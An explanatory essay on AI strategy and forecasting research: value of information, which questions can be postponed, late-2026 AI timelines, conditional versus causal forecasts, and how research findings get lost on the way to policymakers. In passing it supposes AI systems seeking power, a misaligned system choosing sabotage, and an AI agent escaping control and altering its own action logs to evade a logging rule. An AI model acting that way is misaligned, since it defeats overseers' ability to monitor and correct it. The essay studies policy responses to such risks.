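Adding the option to build capacity raised the agency's expected payoff from 2.8 to 4.7 without any research on timelines. That gain of 1.9 is more than ten times the 0.18 that a perfect answer about timelines would have added, after accounting for delay and disbelief. Thinking of the option and working out that it was feasible is also research, but it wouldn't appear on a list of open questions about the future.

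### When an action could help or harm

The agency's worst outcome was a payoff of −2, which came from preparing too early. Some actions can do serious damage if the world doesn't turn out as their supporters expect. This is one source of the uncertainty Muehlhauser found among veterans of the field about whether an action would help or harm.

The case for controls on exporting advanced computer chips to China depends partly on when transformative AI arrives. If it arrives soon, the controls may slow a rival at the critical time. Ord points out that by 2035 they may have backfired, because they give China a reason to build its own chip industry and thirteen years to get good at it. According to Ord, the White House considered this possibility while drafting the controls but was focused on shorter timelines.

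Suppose, for example, that the controls are worth 6 if timelines are short and −4 if they are long, compared with 0 for having no controls. At a 40% chance of short timelines, the expected payoff of the controls is 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. A government then has no reason to prefer either course, although the choice matters a great deal in both cases. Learning whether timelines are short or long would raise the expected payoff to 2.4, because the government could keep the controls only if timelines were short.

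Suppose a policy has a net benefit of 6 if AI timelines are short and 1 if they are long. The size of the benefit is quite uncertain, but a government that only has to say yes or no should say yes either way. Learning which timeline is right wouldn't change that decision, though it could affect how much to spend.

Small disagreements also have larger consequences when it is unclear whether an action would do good or harm. Someone who puts the chance of short timelines at 30% expects the controls to do harm (−1.0), while someone at 50% expects them to do good (+1.0). These two people should campaign against each other although they are only 20 points apart, whereas Kokotajlo and Ord, in the earlier example, were 30 points apart and could support the same plan. A funder who is unsure whether the controls would do good or harm can't hedge by funding both campaigns, because their effects partly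 cancel out.

Strategy researchers can use this to decide which of their disagreements to work on first. If a government is about to adopt a policy that would be hard to reverse, disagreement about whether the policy would do good or harm should come first. Whether it would do some good or a lot can often wait until someone has to set a budget.

### Questions that can't wait

Some questions may be worth leaving for now because they will take much less work to answer later. Lizka Vaintrob, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Rose Hadshar, of the research organisation Forethought, argue this in *Which questions can't we punt?* (23 February 2026), where "punt" means postpone. Strategy researchers have more questions than time, but at some point AI and more human attention will enormously increase the capacity for such research. An answer that would take a person a year of work today might then take very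 little, so today's work on it could be worth orders of magnitude less. The exceptions are research that helps before that point and research that brings better AI help sooner. The three researchers conclude that strategy work should mostly inform the decisions that have to come first.

They treat the early period as ending a month or two after the capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times its level when they wrote. They roughly guess that this will take about five years, with a range of perhaps 1.5 to 15. Counting from publication, that means early 2031, with a range from the summer of 2027 to 2041. A decision due next spring almost certainly falls within the early period, but the estimate is little help for one due in 2032.

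The proposal divides most subjects internally, keeping some questions and postponing others.

| Subject | Work on now | Postpone |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Whether AI systems short of superintelligence might seek power | How to align a superintelligence that appears in a world like today's |
| Concentration of power | Which checks and balances AI will weaken first | How to prevent coups that only much stronger AI would make possible |
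| Law | Rules for managing weaker AI systems | Legal regimes for living alongside superintelligent agents |
| AI welfare | When AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and which decisions would be hard to undo | How exactly companies should respond to each kind of self-report from a model |
| Deals with AI systems | Whether systems able to make deals will arrive before people want to make them | Exactly what goals would lead a misaligned system to accept a deal over sabotage |
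| Space | Limited scoping of what might happen in the medium term | How to divide up galaxies |

Vaintrob and colleagues would assume by default that work on questions about the later stages can wait, and would make exceptions only for specific reasons. It would no longer be enough that a subject is important and neglected. They still recommend a low-effort first attempt at many postponed questions, in case the judgement about timing is wrong. They also keep some very abstract work, such as finding better concepts for describing AI systems, because AI may learn to do research within existing concepts before it can devise good new ones.

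The proposal makes an exception to postponement for research that speeds up useful AI help. This exception follows from earlier work at Forethought. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) advised people working on existential risk to speed up the AI applications that would help most and to plan for a world with abundant cognition.

Ord replied that the argument would hold if people knew which topics would later receive a hundred times as much work, but they don't. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI does more than 100 times as much work on a question before anyone needs the answer, and a 50% chance that it adds almost nothing. Research done today would keep less than 1% of its value in the first case and all of it in the second, so it is worth about half as much as it would be with no chance of AI help. If the chance of AI help were 90%, it would be worth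 about a tenth as much.

Ord thinks that the prospect of AI help should affect the choice of research without ruling topics out. A researcher's best project on one subject can easily be more than twice as good as their best project on another, so a project often remains the best choice even if its value is halved. If the value of extra work on a question is inversely proportional to the work already done, the field should do half as much work on a question with a 50% chance of becoming obsolete as on an equally important question with no such risk. For a question with a 90% chance, it should do a tenth as much, which is still a good deal more than a quick first attempt.

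Ord doubts that the chance reaches 90% for many questions. The rapid progress might happen inside a company that doesn't study strategy, or outsiders might lack access to its tools. AI might become excellent at engineering well before it is good at philosophy. People might also need the answer earlier than they expect, because new ideas take time to win support.

Cotton-Barratt accepted the arithmetic but thought 90% was easier to reach. People before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity for thinking about space by the time anyone went to the Moon. He also argued that a researcher who works on a late question as insurance should plan for worlds where AI help never comes. Those worlds probably look worse, and it is unclear whether work today has more influence over them. Ord agreed with this reasoning and thought that making timely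 AI help more likely could be important, but he still found 90% hard to reach for most questions.

Other readers objected that monitoring for new diseases and building defences against them takes time that faster thinking can't remove, so someone has to identify the need early. One reader thought the best reason to work on AI welfare now was to keep bad norms from becoming fixed. Both objections fit the proposal's test, since the relevant decision comes early even if the worst problem comes late. But they show that sorting questions by subject is risky, and that sorting requires some knowledge of when governments and companies will commit themselves.

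Some of the expected help has already arrived. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, which used to require a team of people, thousands of dollars and several weeks. Strategy researchers therefore have less reason to spend months on an ordinary forecast. It is still unclear how well these systems forecast what would happen if a government took a particular action, which is the kind of forecast the agency in the example would need to fill in its payoffs.

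## Why probability forecasts seldom say what to do

The agency in the earlier example could use a probability to decide because it had already worked out how well each option would turn out on short and long timelines. Published forecasts about AI seldom include that comparison. Most give a date, or the chance that something happens by a date, and readers have to work out what depends on it.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews these forecasts for RAND, an American policy research organisation. Language models drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction, and the researchers checked and revised it. The errors they had to remove included references to papers that did not exist. The review mostly uses the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for systems that can do most economically valuable work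 at least as well as people.

The review finds that forecast dates for AGI have moved much closer over the past five years. The review also concludes that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would change the outcome. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a particular policy would lower that chance to 10% or raise it to 30%.

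### Where timelines stand in late 2026

The forecast date depends heavily on the question. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers' median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but 69 years is a long time to allow for that. Rewording a single definition can also move the answers by ten to fifteen years. Even careful readers can lose track of the definitions. The RAND review's summary describes high-level machine intelligence as machines that outperform humans at every task, but a later chapter describes it as systems that do most jobs at least as well as a typical person, which is a much lower bar.

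The forecasts with the shortest timelines moved sharply this autumn. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. They work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. The term means, roughly, that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human research team without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

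Their main reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, from which they infer that AI is speeding up progress to about 1.7 times what it would be without AI. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments) when most of its panel would agree that AGI exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median year of 2050. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. Both years assume that it happens this century. If we allow for the experts' 20% chance that it doesn't, and interpolate between their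 2050 and the 2065 they gave for a 75% chance, their date for even odds is about 2057.

| Forecasters or method | Event | Earlier central estimate | Later central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | High-level machine intelligence | 2060 (in 2022) | 2047 (in 2023) |
| Survey of AI researchers | Full automation of labour | 2164 (in 2022) | 2116 (in 2023) |
| Metaculus, a forecasting platform | AGI, by the platform's relatively low bar | About 2070 (in 2020) | About 2033 (in early 2026) |
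| Models based on computing power | Transformative AI | About 2050 (in 2020) | Around 2030 (with updated trends) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | – | 2050, if it happens by 2100 (in spring 2026) |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028, for the most bullish member (in August 2026) | 2027 (in November 2026) |

Different definitions can't explain much of the gap between the forecasts of the institute's panel and the AI Futures Project. The panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The white-collar AI that Lifland and colleagues think may arrive before 2028 has to beat top experts at virtually everything, which is in some ways a harder test.

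People who forecast earlier dates have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This spring, the institute's panel also underestimated progress. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. METR measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

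But an 18-month record of capability forecasts is much weaker evidence about the 2040s. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can check forecasters' accuracy on AGI itself, because no AGI forecast has come due yet.

Even if everybody accepted the 2027 forecast, they could still disagree about what to do. Lifland and colleagues conclude that companies should pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI, ideally across the whole industry and then under an international agreement. That conclusion also depends on their beliefs that companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher and that China could probably steal the recipe for training one. A reader who thinks alignment is going well could accept all their dates and oppose the pause.

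Dates matter for some choices. In RAND's 2024 exercises about the arrival of AGI, participants' policy recommendations varied greatly with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had. For the agency in the earlier example, building capacity was the best option up to a 69% chance of short timelines. Someone who puts 65% on the automation of all white-collar work before 2028 is probably above 69% for the spring of 2031, and should tell the agency to prepare now. They can give that advice only because the example includes payoffs for each option.

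### Conditional and causal forecasts

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to ask conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic scenarios. This would tie forecasts to choices but create a new problem.

A conditional forecast, written P(B | A), is the probability of event B given that event A occurs. A causal forecast, written P(B | do(A)), is the probability of B if somebody intervenes to make A happen, whatever else is going on. B can be more likely when A occurs than when it doesn't, even if making A happen would reduce the chance of B.

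Suppose the world may or may not be dangerous, and a legislature is more likely to pass an AI safety law if the world is dangerous.

| | Dangerous world | Safer world |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Chance that the law passes | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Risk of catastrophe without the law | 20% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe with the law | 15% | 1.5% |

The law cuts the risk by a quarter in both worlds. Now suppose that forecasters know everything in the table except which world they are in, and somebody asks for the risk given that the law passes. The law passes with a probability of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. The dangerous world accounts for 0.24 of this, so if the law passes, there is a 63% chance that the world is dangerous. The risk given the law is therefore:

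0.63 × 15% + 0.37 × 1.5% ≈ 10.0%

If the law fails, there is only about a 10% chance that the world is dangerous (0.06 out of 0.62), and the risk is:

0.10 × 20% + 0.90 × 2% ≈ 3.7% (using unrounded probabilities)

Both forecasts are correct. A legislator who read them as the effect of the law would think that it made a catastrophe more than two and a half times as likely, and would vote against it. The legislator should instead compare passing the law in both worlds with passing it in neither:

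- Law in both worlds: 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 1.5% = 5.55%
- Law in neither: 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 2% = 7.4%

The conditional forecasts mislead because they compare different mixtures of worlds. In the worlds where the law passes, the risk would have been 13.4% without it, so the law lowers the risk by more than three percentage points. The 3.7% figure is for the worlds where the law doesn't pass, which were on average much safer to begin with.

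A moderate correlation can hide the benefit. If the law had only a 31% chance of passing in the dangerous world and the same 20% chance in the safer one, both conditional forecasts would be about 6.9%. The law would appear to have no effect, although it still cuts the risk by a quarter wherever it passes.

Forecasters can easily fix the problem in this example by estimating the risk with and without the law in each world, then weighting the worlds by 0.3 and 0.7 in both cases. In practice, someone first has to identify everything that makes both the law and the catastrophe more likely, which might include a recent accident, a shift in public opinion or secret intelligence.

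*Introducing Decision Forecasts*, by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, gives an example of this problem. FutureSearch asked Claude Opus 5 for the chance of an AI-caused event doing more than $1 billion in damage. The model gave about 62% if the United States legislated a pause on training the most advanced systems before the end of 2026, and about 8% if it did not. If the law caused this difference, a pause would make such a disaster roughly eight times as likely. But the model gave the law only a 1.5% chance, and reasoned that Congress and the president would enact it so quickly only after a severe shock, which would explain both the law and the damage. FutureSearch considers the forecast well reasoned but thinks it answers the wrong question.

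The same difficulty affects surveys of human experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects 500,000 deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. These diseases killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. Much of the difference between the two forecasts may well be causal, since better AI could speed up the search for drugs and vaccines. Some of it may not be, because a world with rapid AI progress might also be richer. A health minister also can't choose "rapid AI progress", only things like a research grant or a change in drug regulation, and the survey's two scenarios don't isolate the effects of such measures.

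Everyday language makes it easy to confuse conditional forecasts with causal ones. As an example of a conditional question, Alexander asks how a Democratic victory at the next election would affect the chances of a stock market crash. The word "affect" implies causation, but a conditional probability would also reflect whatever had made the Democrats win.

People who manage disasters need estimates of how much their actions would change the outcome. At a June panel reported by Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Juliette Kayyem, a former assistant secretary at the US Department of Homeland Security, said that success means fewer deaths than there would otherwise have been, for instance 4,000 instead of 100,000. Only one of those outcomes can happen, so nobody can observe the difference directly.

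### When a forecast can guide a decision

FutureSearch has no general way to produce causal forecasts. It instead restricts its product to decisions that meet four conditions:

1. Someone specific is deciding.
2. That person supplies the context.
3. The decision is soon.
4. The decision is hard to undo.

The conditions are meant to stop a forecaster from treating the decision as a clue about the state of the world. If a committee is deciding, the forecaster starts to wonder what would have persuaded its members. If the decision is a year away, the forecaster has to guess what happens in the meantime. If the decision is easy to reverse, "no law this month" may just mean a law next month, and the two options become hard to distinguish. The forecaster also needs context, because a forecaster who knows less than the person deciding can seldom add much.

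| Condition | A national AI law | A single grant |
|---|---|---|
| Someone specific is deciding | No. Many legislators vote, and others can often block or amend the law | Usually, if one grantmaker has the final say |
| That person supplies the context | Only in part, since no one person knows what all the others know and want | Yes, mostly through the application |
| The decision is soon | Sometimes, if a vote is already scheduled | Yes, in the current funding round |
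| The decision is hard to undo | Only in part. A later vote can repeal the law, or pass one that failed | Yes, once the money has gone |

FutureSearch recommends its forecasts for grantmaking and says that it did not fix the AI pause example. An official could still get some use from the forecasts by asking about a smaller decision. For example, a minister who must decide by Friday whether to back a bill can ask how endorsing it publicly would change its chances of passing. That question comes much closer to meeting the conditions, although the answer would not show whether the bill would do any good.

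Forecasts about grants have a similar limitation. FutureSearch's system helps the grantmaker write a question about what the applicant is trying to achieve, then forecasts the result with no, partial and full funding. It might find that $200,000 raises the chance that the applicant finishes a test for deceptive AI from 20% to 60%. The grantmaker would still have to judge whether the test would make AI safer, and whether another project would do more with the money. If the main doubt about a project is whether it would help or harm, a more accurate forecast of whether it will be finished doesn't resolve that doubt.

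FutureSearch tells its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker and to treat each option as a separate hypothetical. The forecaster must also count other people's reactions, so a donation that attracts further donors gets credit for their donations too. A user who plans to give anonymously can say so and get a different answer. FutureSearch used to think a donation had one well-defined causal effect, but now thinks there are several legitimate questions about its effect, depending on whether the donor wants to count follow-on funding or plans to advise the recipient.

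FutureSearch can check its ordinary forecasts against events, but it can't check its forecasts of a grant's effects this way, because nobody finds out what would have happened without the money. Its claim that the system advises as well as a great human forecaster is based on reading the system's reasoning, and the company has an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. A better test would take applications that a funder considers equally good, fund half of them by lottery, and see whether the forecast effects match the difference between the two groups.

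### The dispute over funding forecasting

In 2026 a well-known forecaster, who had been the top-ranked user of the prediction platform Manifold for about a year, argued that philanthropists should stop paying for forecasting. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* is aimed at effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most cost-effective ways of doing good, and estimates that the movement's funders have put nearly $100 million into forecasting. The post cites results from other causes, such as hundreds of millions of hens out of cages and about 200,000 lives saved from malaria, but finds very little evidence that forecasting has led anyone to make demonstrably better decisions.

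The post compares forecasting to cryptocurrency because supporters of both look for problems their tool might solve. The author argues that if forecasts were valuable, most of the money would go to forecasting teams or to markets on important questions, but much of it has gone to platforms and software. The author also thinks that forecasting survives because it is fun, since people can spend an evening correcting a market from 57% to 53% and feel that they have improved the world's understanding.

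The $100 million is a rough figure. The post lists the Swift Centre among the groups that received millions, but a representative of the centre replied that it had not, and that most of its earnings come from organisations that want forecasts for their own decisions. The author accepted the correction. The representative agreed that too much money had probably gone to platforms and research, but said the centre had helped leading AI companies with decisions and was advising a British minister's team on a central policy. Clients pay for the work, which is some evidence that they find it useful, though organisations also pay for advice they ignore.

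In a longer defense of the field, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute said that the institute has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their systems' capabilities and has advised senior American national security officials, but can't publish most of the details. The chief executive would compare it with think tanks and with projects that collect data for everyone, whose effects are also hard to trace. Governments and philanthropists spend billions on AI policy, so it seems reasonable to spend a very small fraction of that on learning whose predictions deserve trust.

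The chief executive's example is economic policy. Economists have a lot of influence over how governments prepare for AI, and some AI researchers think economists badly underestimate AI. If both groups record their forecasts now, governments can later see which group was right. This is a sensible use of forecasts, and it doesn't require anyone to estimate a policy's effect. But it takes time, and if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, governments may have to act before the two groups' track records differ enough to show whom to trust.

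The reply's author also concedes that the impact of forecasting research "has been far from the dream I've long had for it", and that most efforts to make it directly useful to decision-makers began only in the last few years. Researchers still find it hard to identify people who forecast AI accurately, and to combine group forecasts with detailed individual research. They also struggle to fit conditional policy forecasts to what decision-makers need, a problem similar to the one RAND identified.

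The chief executive nevertheless thinks conditional policy forecasts are often the most helpful kind, such as forecasts of how much various safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks. As worded, that example is a causal question. A survey has an advantage over a prediction market here, because experts can estimate an effect directly, while a market can pay out only on events that happen. However, nobody can score the experts' answers in the usual way.

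The clearest public case of a forecast influencing a decision comes from grantmaking. In the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, forecasters predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. The tournament also showed that disagreements about AI's impact did not depend on progress on those benchmarks. Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better benchmarks. The institute says it was told that the tournament played a role in the idea and its launch, and the call for proposals cites the tournament. It is unclear whether Coefficient Giving would have made the call anyway. The decision came fairly close to meeting FutureSearch's conditions, since a specific funder was choosing what to fund.

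Other cases are weaker. Cotra's timelines report confirmed a bet Open Philanthropy had already made. The institute's work with AI companies may have changed important decisions, as its chief executive believes, but outsiders can't check. Another reader objected that saying a forecast "informed" a policy isn't enough. The chief executive agreed and explained that the institute had mostly shared the details with its funders. A forecast can also change a decision for the worse. The original post's author suspected that helping AI companies does net harm, but admitted not knowing enough to judge.

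The critic is right that there is little public evidence for a field that has received so much money. Secrecy explains some of this, so the lack of evidence doesn't show that the forecasts had no effect. Funders could learn more by asking forecasting groups to record what each client intends to do before receiving a forecast and what the client does afterwards. Even a confidential record of twenty such decisions would be more informative than a list of newspapers that cited the work.

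The AI forecasters described earlier also weaken the case for funding more platforms. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. At the Harvard panel, Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, argued that researchers should start with questions policymakers care about rather than with the academic literature.

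Those questions are often in areas where forecasters have done worst. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, and finds that its technical predictions held up while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. Forecasting the effect of an AI law requires predicting how companies would comply, how rival countries would respond and whether the next government would keep the law.

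## What happens to a finding on its way to an official or executive

A minister or company head seldom reads a study in its published form. Somebody summarises it, an adviser decides whether it matters, senior staff check the adviser's note, and the decision-maker gets a page or a short meeting. Each person along the way has good reasons to cut something, and usually can't restore what others have already cut.

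Suppose researchers estimate a 12% chance (plausible range 3% to 30%) that an AI company will lose control of one of its agents within two years. They also find that compulsory logging of agents' actions would cut the chance by a third, provided the agents can't alter the logs. The finding might then be shortened as follows.

| Stage | What is left of the finding | What has gone, and why |
|---|---|---|
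| Summary | A 12% chance within two years, which logging would cut by a third | The range and the proviso about altered logs, to save space |
| Adviser's note | The same figures, with a recommendation to make logging compulsory | The reasoning behind the estimate, because the adviser covers a dozen other subjects |
| Clearance by senior staff | An incident within two years is "unlikely", and compulsory logging "may help" | The 12% and the one-third, because they look too technical |
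| Meeting | Compulsory logging may help, but companies will object to the cost | The two-year period, because the minister asks mostly about industry |
| Decision | A consultation on voluntary logging | Compulsion, because nobody in the room can say how much it would achieve |

The proviso may have been the most useful part, because a minister who knew about it could have asked for logs that agents can't alter. Instead, the consultation may produce a rule that a misbehaving agent can get around.

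### Getting past the first reader

The first reader is often quite junior. *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, by the pseudonymous writers Orpheus and hath, discusses the 50 to 70 meetings that Orpheus held with congressional staff in May and June 2023 while working with the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. In a typical congressional office, the chief of staff has the most influence, followed by the legislative director, the legislative assistants and the legislative correspondents. Orpheus mostly met assistants and correspondents, so an idea they liked still had to get past at least one more senior person before it reached the member of Congress.

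These staff had about a hundred priorities each. Many were eager to learn about AI, but they needed answers to basic questions, such as what a large language model is and how many companies build the most advanced systems. They often asked whether Orpheus had draft legislation. Orpheus had a response to a government consultation that was more than 20 pages long. It later wished the response had been much shorter and had come with a draft bill and a printed one-page summary. Only about a tenth of the offices were considering introducing an AI bill or playing a central part in someone else's.

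Newer accounts describe the same shortage of time. García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, reports that British MPs typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituency problems. Members of the House of Lords often have fewer, and some have none. García Martínez briefs politicians for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI. *You should start a local org to lobby your representatives* describes legislative assistants in the United States who cover too many topics to keep up with AI risk.

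Written research also has a lot of competition. The White House received more than 10,000 comments on its AI Action Plan, according to Wagstaff (2026), in *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*. Wagstaff, a computer scientist who advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024, recommends writing a one-page brief and, ideally, delivering it in person. Kelly's office began by listing ideas for AI legislation, and the senator chose priorities from the list before anyone developed the details, so a finding had to make sense as a single list item. One idea that became a bill was a national campaign to teach consumers about AI, which Kelly and a Republican colleague introduced in July 2024. That Congress ended without passing it, and its supporters reintroduced it in May 2025.

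A short brief can still fail if it doesn't suggest anything the reader can do. By February 2026, García Martínez had given 140 introductory briefings to British parliamentarians and their staff. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez recalls a parliamentarian who interrupted one of them to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" The parliamentarian explained that someone could go home very aware of the problem and still not know what to do. García Martínez now raises possible next steps earlier in the conversation.

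Politicians also have to explain their positions to other people. An MP who is asked about a campaign they have backed needs an argument they can repeat from memory. That need is reasonable, but it favours findings that fit in a sentence. "AI is grown, not built" stays intact when people repeat it, but a result that holds only under two conditions probably doesn't.

It is hard to tell from a meeting whether a finding has got through. Orpheus and García Martínez both warn that staff and politicians are polite to visitors whatever they think of them, so they look for actions such as an introduction to a colleague, a follow-up question or public support for a campaign. By that standard, most of Orpheus's meetings achieved little. Orpheus thought most of the trip's impact came from finding allies, and counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction risk and could help with legislation.

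Decision-makers may choose a programme with a smaller measured effect because an adviser they trust recommends it. For *Local Knowledge, Formal Evidence, and Policy Decisions*, Vivalt, Coville and KC asked 156 policy professionals to choose between hypothetical programmes. The participants were recruited from five workshops with help from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Policymakers would accept an effect on school enrolment that was 5.0 percentage points smaller if a local expert recommended the programme. This can be sensible, because the expert may know why a programme that worked elsewhere would fail locally. AI policy has far fewer measured effects to weigh against an adviser's opinion, so the choice of adviser probably matters even more.

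### Clearance and the loss of numbers

British officials ask a minister for a decision in a document called a submission, which goes through senior officials and the minister's private office before it reaches the minister. A former senior policy adviser at the Treasury, who now directs the Swift Centre, thinks a submission containing a raw percentage will probably be sent back as too technical, and that if the percentage reaches the minister, the minister probably won't know how to use it. The adviser had worked with ministers who couldn't read a graph properly.

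Officials can replace a percentage with a phrase such as "very likely", but readers may not understand it as intended. The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "unlikely" as one below 33%. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a survey that tested such phrases on almost 11,000 people in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability each was meant to convey. One randomly chosen group could consult the panel's table of definitions, while the other saw the numbers in the sentence itself, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

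In every country, people read the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Fordham University, Budescu's employer, reports that most took "very likely" to mean around 70%. With only the table to help them, about 19% of participants gave an estimate for "very likely" that fit the panel's definition. Putting the numbers in the sentence raised this to about 37%. For "very unlikely", the share rose from about 16% to 32%.

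These are large gains, but most readers still gave an answer outside the stated range. Budescu told Verma, Howgego and Padma that some people's own views of the climate may have influenced their estimates. Budescu also recommends changing the definitions to match ordinary usage. In British and Australian samples, definitions based on how Americans use the words fitted about 40% of readings, compared with 26% for the panel's definitions.

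The participants were members of the public, and ministers may do better. If they don't, the misreading could change a decision. For the agency in the earlier example, a 92% chance of short timelines calls for immediate preparation, but a 65% chance does not. If the 92% becomes "very likely" during clearance and the minister takes that to mean 65%, the agency will only build capacity. Words are even less useful for rare disasters, since a 1% risk and a 9% risk are both "very unlikely" on the panel's scale.

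The Treasury adviser nevertheless doesn't think the main task is to give ministers more probability estimates. Senior officials often don't know which risks to look at, so a precise forecast may answer a question they haven't asked. People who build AI forecasting tools, some of them in government, told the adviser that their users wanted help finding the right questions more than probabilities.

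The adviser thinks numbers help most when they expose a disagreement. Two officials can both call an event "likely" and leave a meeting thinking they agree. If they have to write down a probability, they may find that they are 40 percentage points apart, and can then work out why. In the earlier example of chip export controls, a gap of only 20 points put two people on opposite sides. Officials can use the forecast among themselves before clearance, then send the minister a better-reasoned memo with no percentages in it.

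The adviser has a stake in this conclusion, because the Swift Centre runs forecasting workshops and has struggled to get funding for them. But an analyst with more than a decade in commercial forecasting described much the same thing. Experienced clients gave the published number little attention and wanted to question the forecaster about the assumptions. Less experienced clients wanted a headline figure, and clients lost interest if the honest answer was a range spanning four orders of magnitude. Many forecasts about AI have ranges nearly as wide, so decision-makers may get more from talking to the forecasters in person than from reading their reports.

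### Whether evidence changes what governments do

Field experiments on ordinary policies show how much of this loss comes from people not hearing about evidence and how much comes later. In the most encouraging one, *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention in Brazil to a 45-minute session about research on letters that remind people to pay their taxes. The letters are cheap, and the research shows that they work. About 38% of the invited mayors came, and they left with a printed brief. After 15 to 24 months, attending had raised the chance that a municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points, from a base of 32%.

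That is a big effect for one short session. But inviting a mayor raised the chance of adoption by only about four percentage points, because fewer than four in ten accepted.

The same team asked 764 municipal officials, mostly mayors, to estimate the effect of early childhood programmes, and offered to sell them the results of real studies. On average, the officials would give up about $36 of an experimental budget to see a result. They moved their estimates towards the study's finding, and further when the study was larger. About a quarter didn't change their minds, but Hjort and colleagues found little sign that officials interpreted results to suit what they already believed.

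*Training Policy Makers in Econometrics* gives a less hopeful reading of the wider literature, in which policymakers are highly averse to changing their beliefs and reason their way back to their first choice. Both readings could be right, since a mayor has little to lose by changing position on a reminder letter, while a minister who has promised voters an AI boom has more to lose.

Vivalt and Coville looked at how people weigh new evidence. In their model, an ideal reasoner who expects a programme to have an effect μ and then sees a study with the result Y should move to:

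μ<sub>new</sub> = μ + k(Y − μ), where k = v<sub>prior</sub> / (v<sub>prior</sub> + v<sub>study</sub>)

Here, v<sub>prior</sub> is the variance of the person's original belief and v<sub>study</sub> is the variance of the study's result, so a less precise study gets a smaller weight. Suppose an official expects a gain of 4 points and a study finds 8. If the two variances are equal, k is one half and the official should expect 6 points. If the study's variance is three times that of the official's belief, k is one quarter and the official should expect 5.

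In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) tested how policymakers, aid agency staff and researchers respond to new evidence, mainly at development bank workshops. They recorded each person's beliefs about a programme, showed them results with varying effects and precision, and recorded their beliefs again. People paid too little attention to precision and changed their beliefs more when the news was good. Together, these biases could lead someone to expect an effect almost 10% larger than an ideal reasoner would, with a range of uncertainty 31% narrower. The researchers in the sample were not significantly less biased than the policymakers.

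Participants took precision into account more when they saw a study's sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval. Vivalt and Coville also point out that more senior officials often have no time to read research and may rely on briefings from people like the participants. If a briefer is overconfident, the official has no easy way to notice.

Even governments that run their own trials often don't act on the results. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up 73 randomised trials in 30 American cities. Each trial tested a letter, email or similar message meant to get residents to do something, such as pay a bill on time. The evidence was local, the changes were cheap, and city staff had helped to design them. The cities later used the tested version in only 27% of cases.

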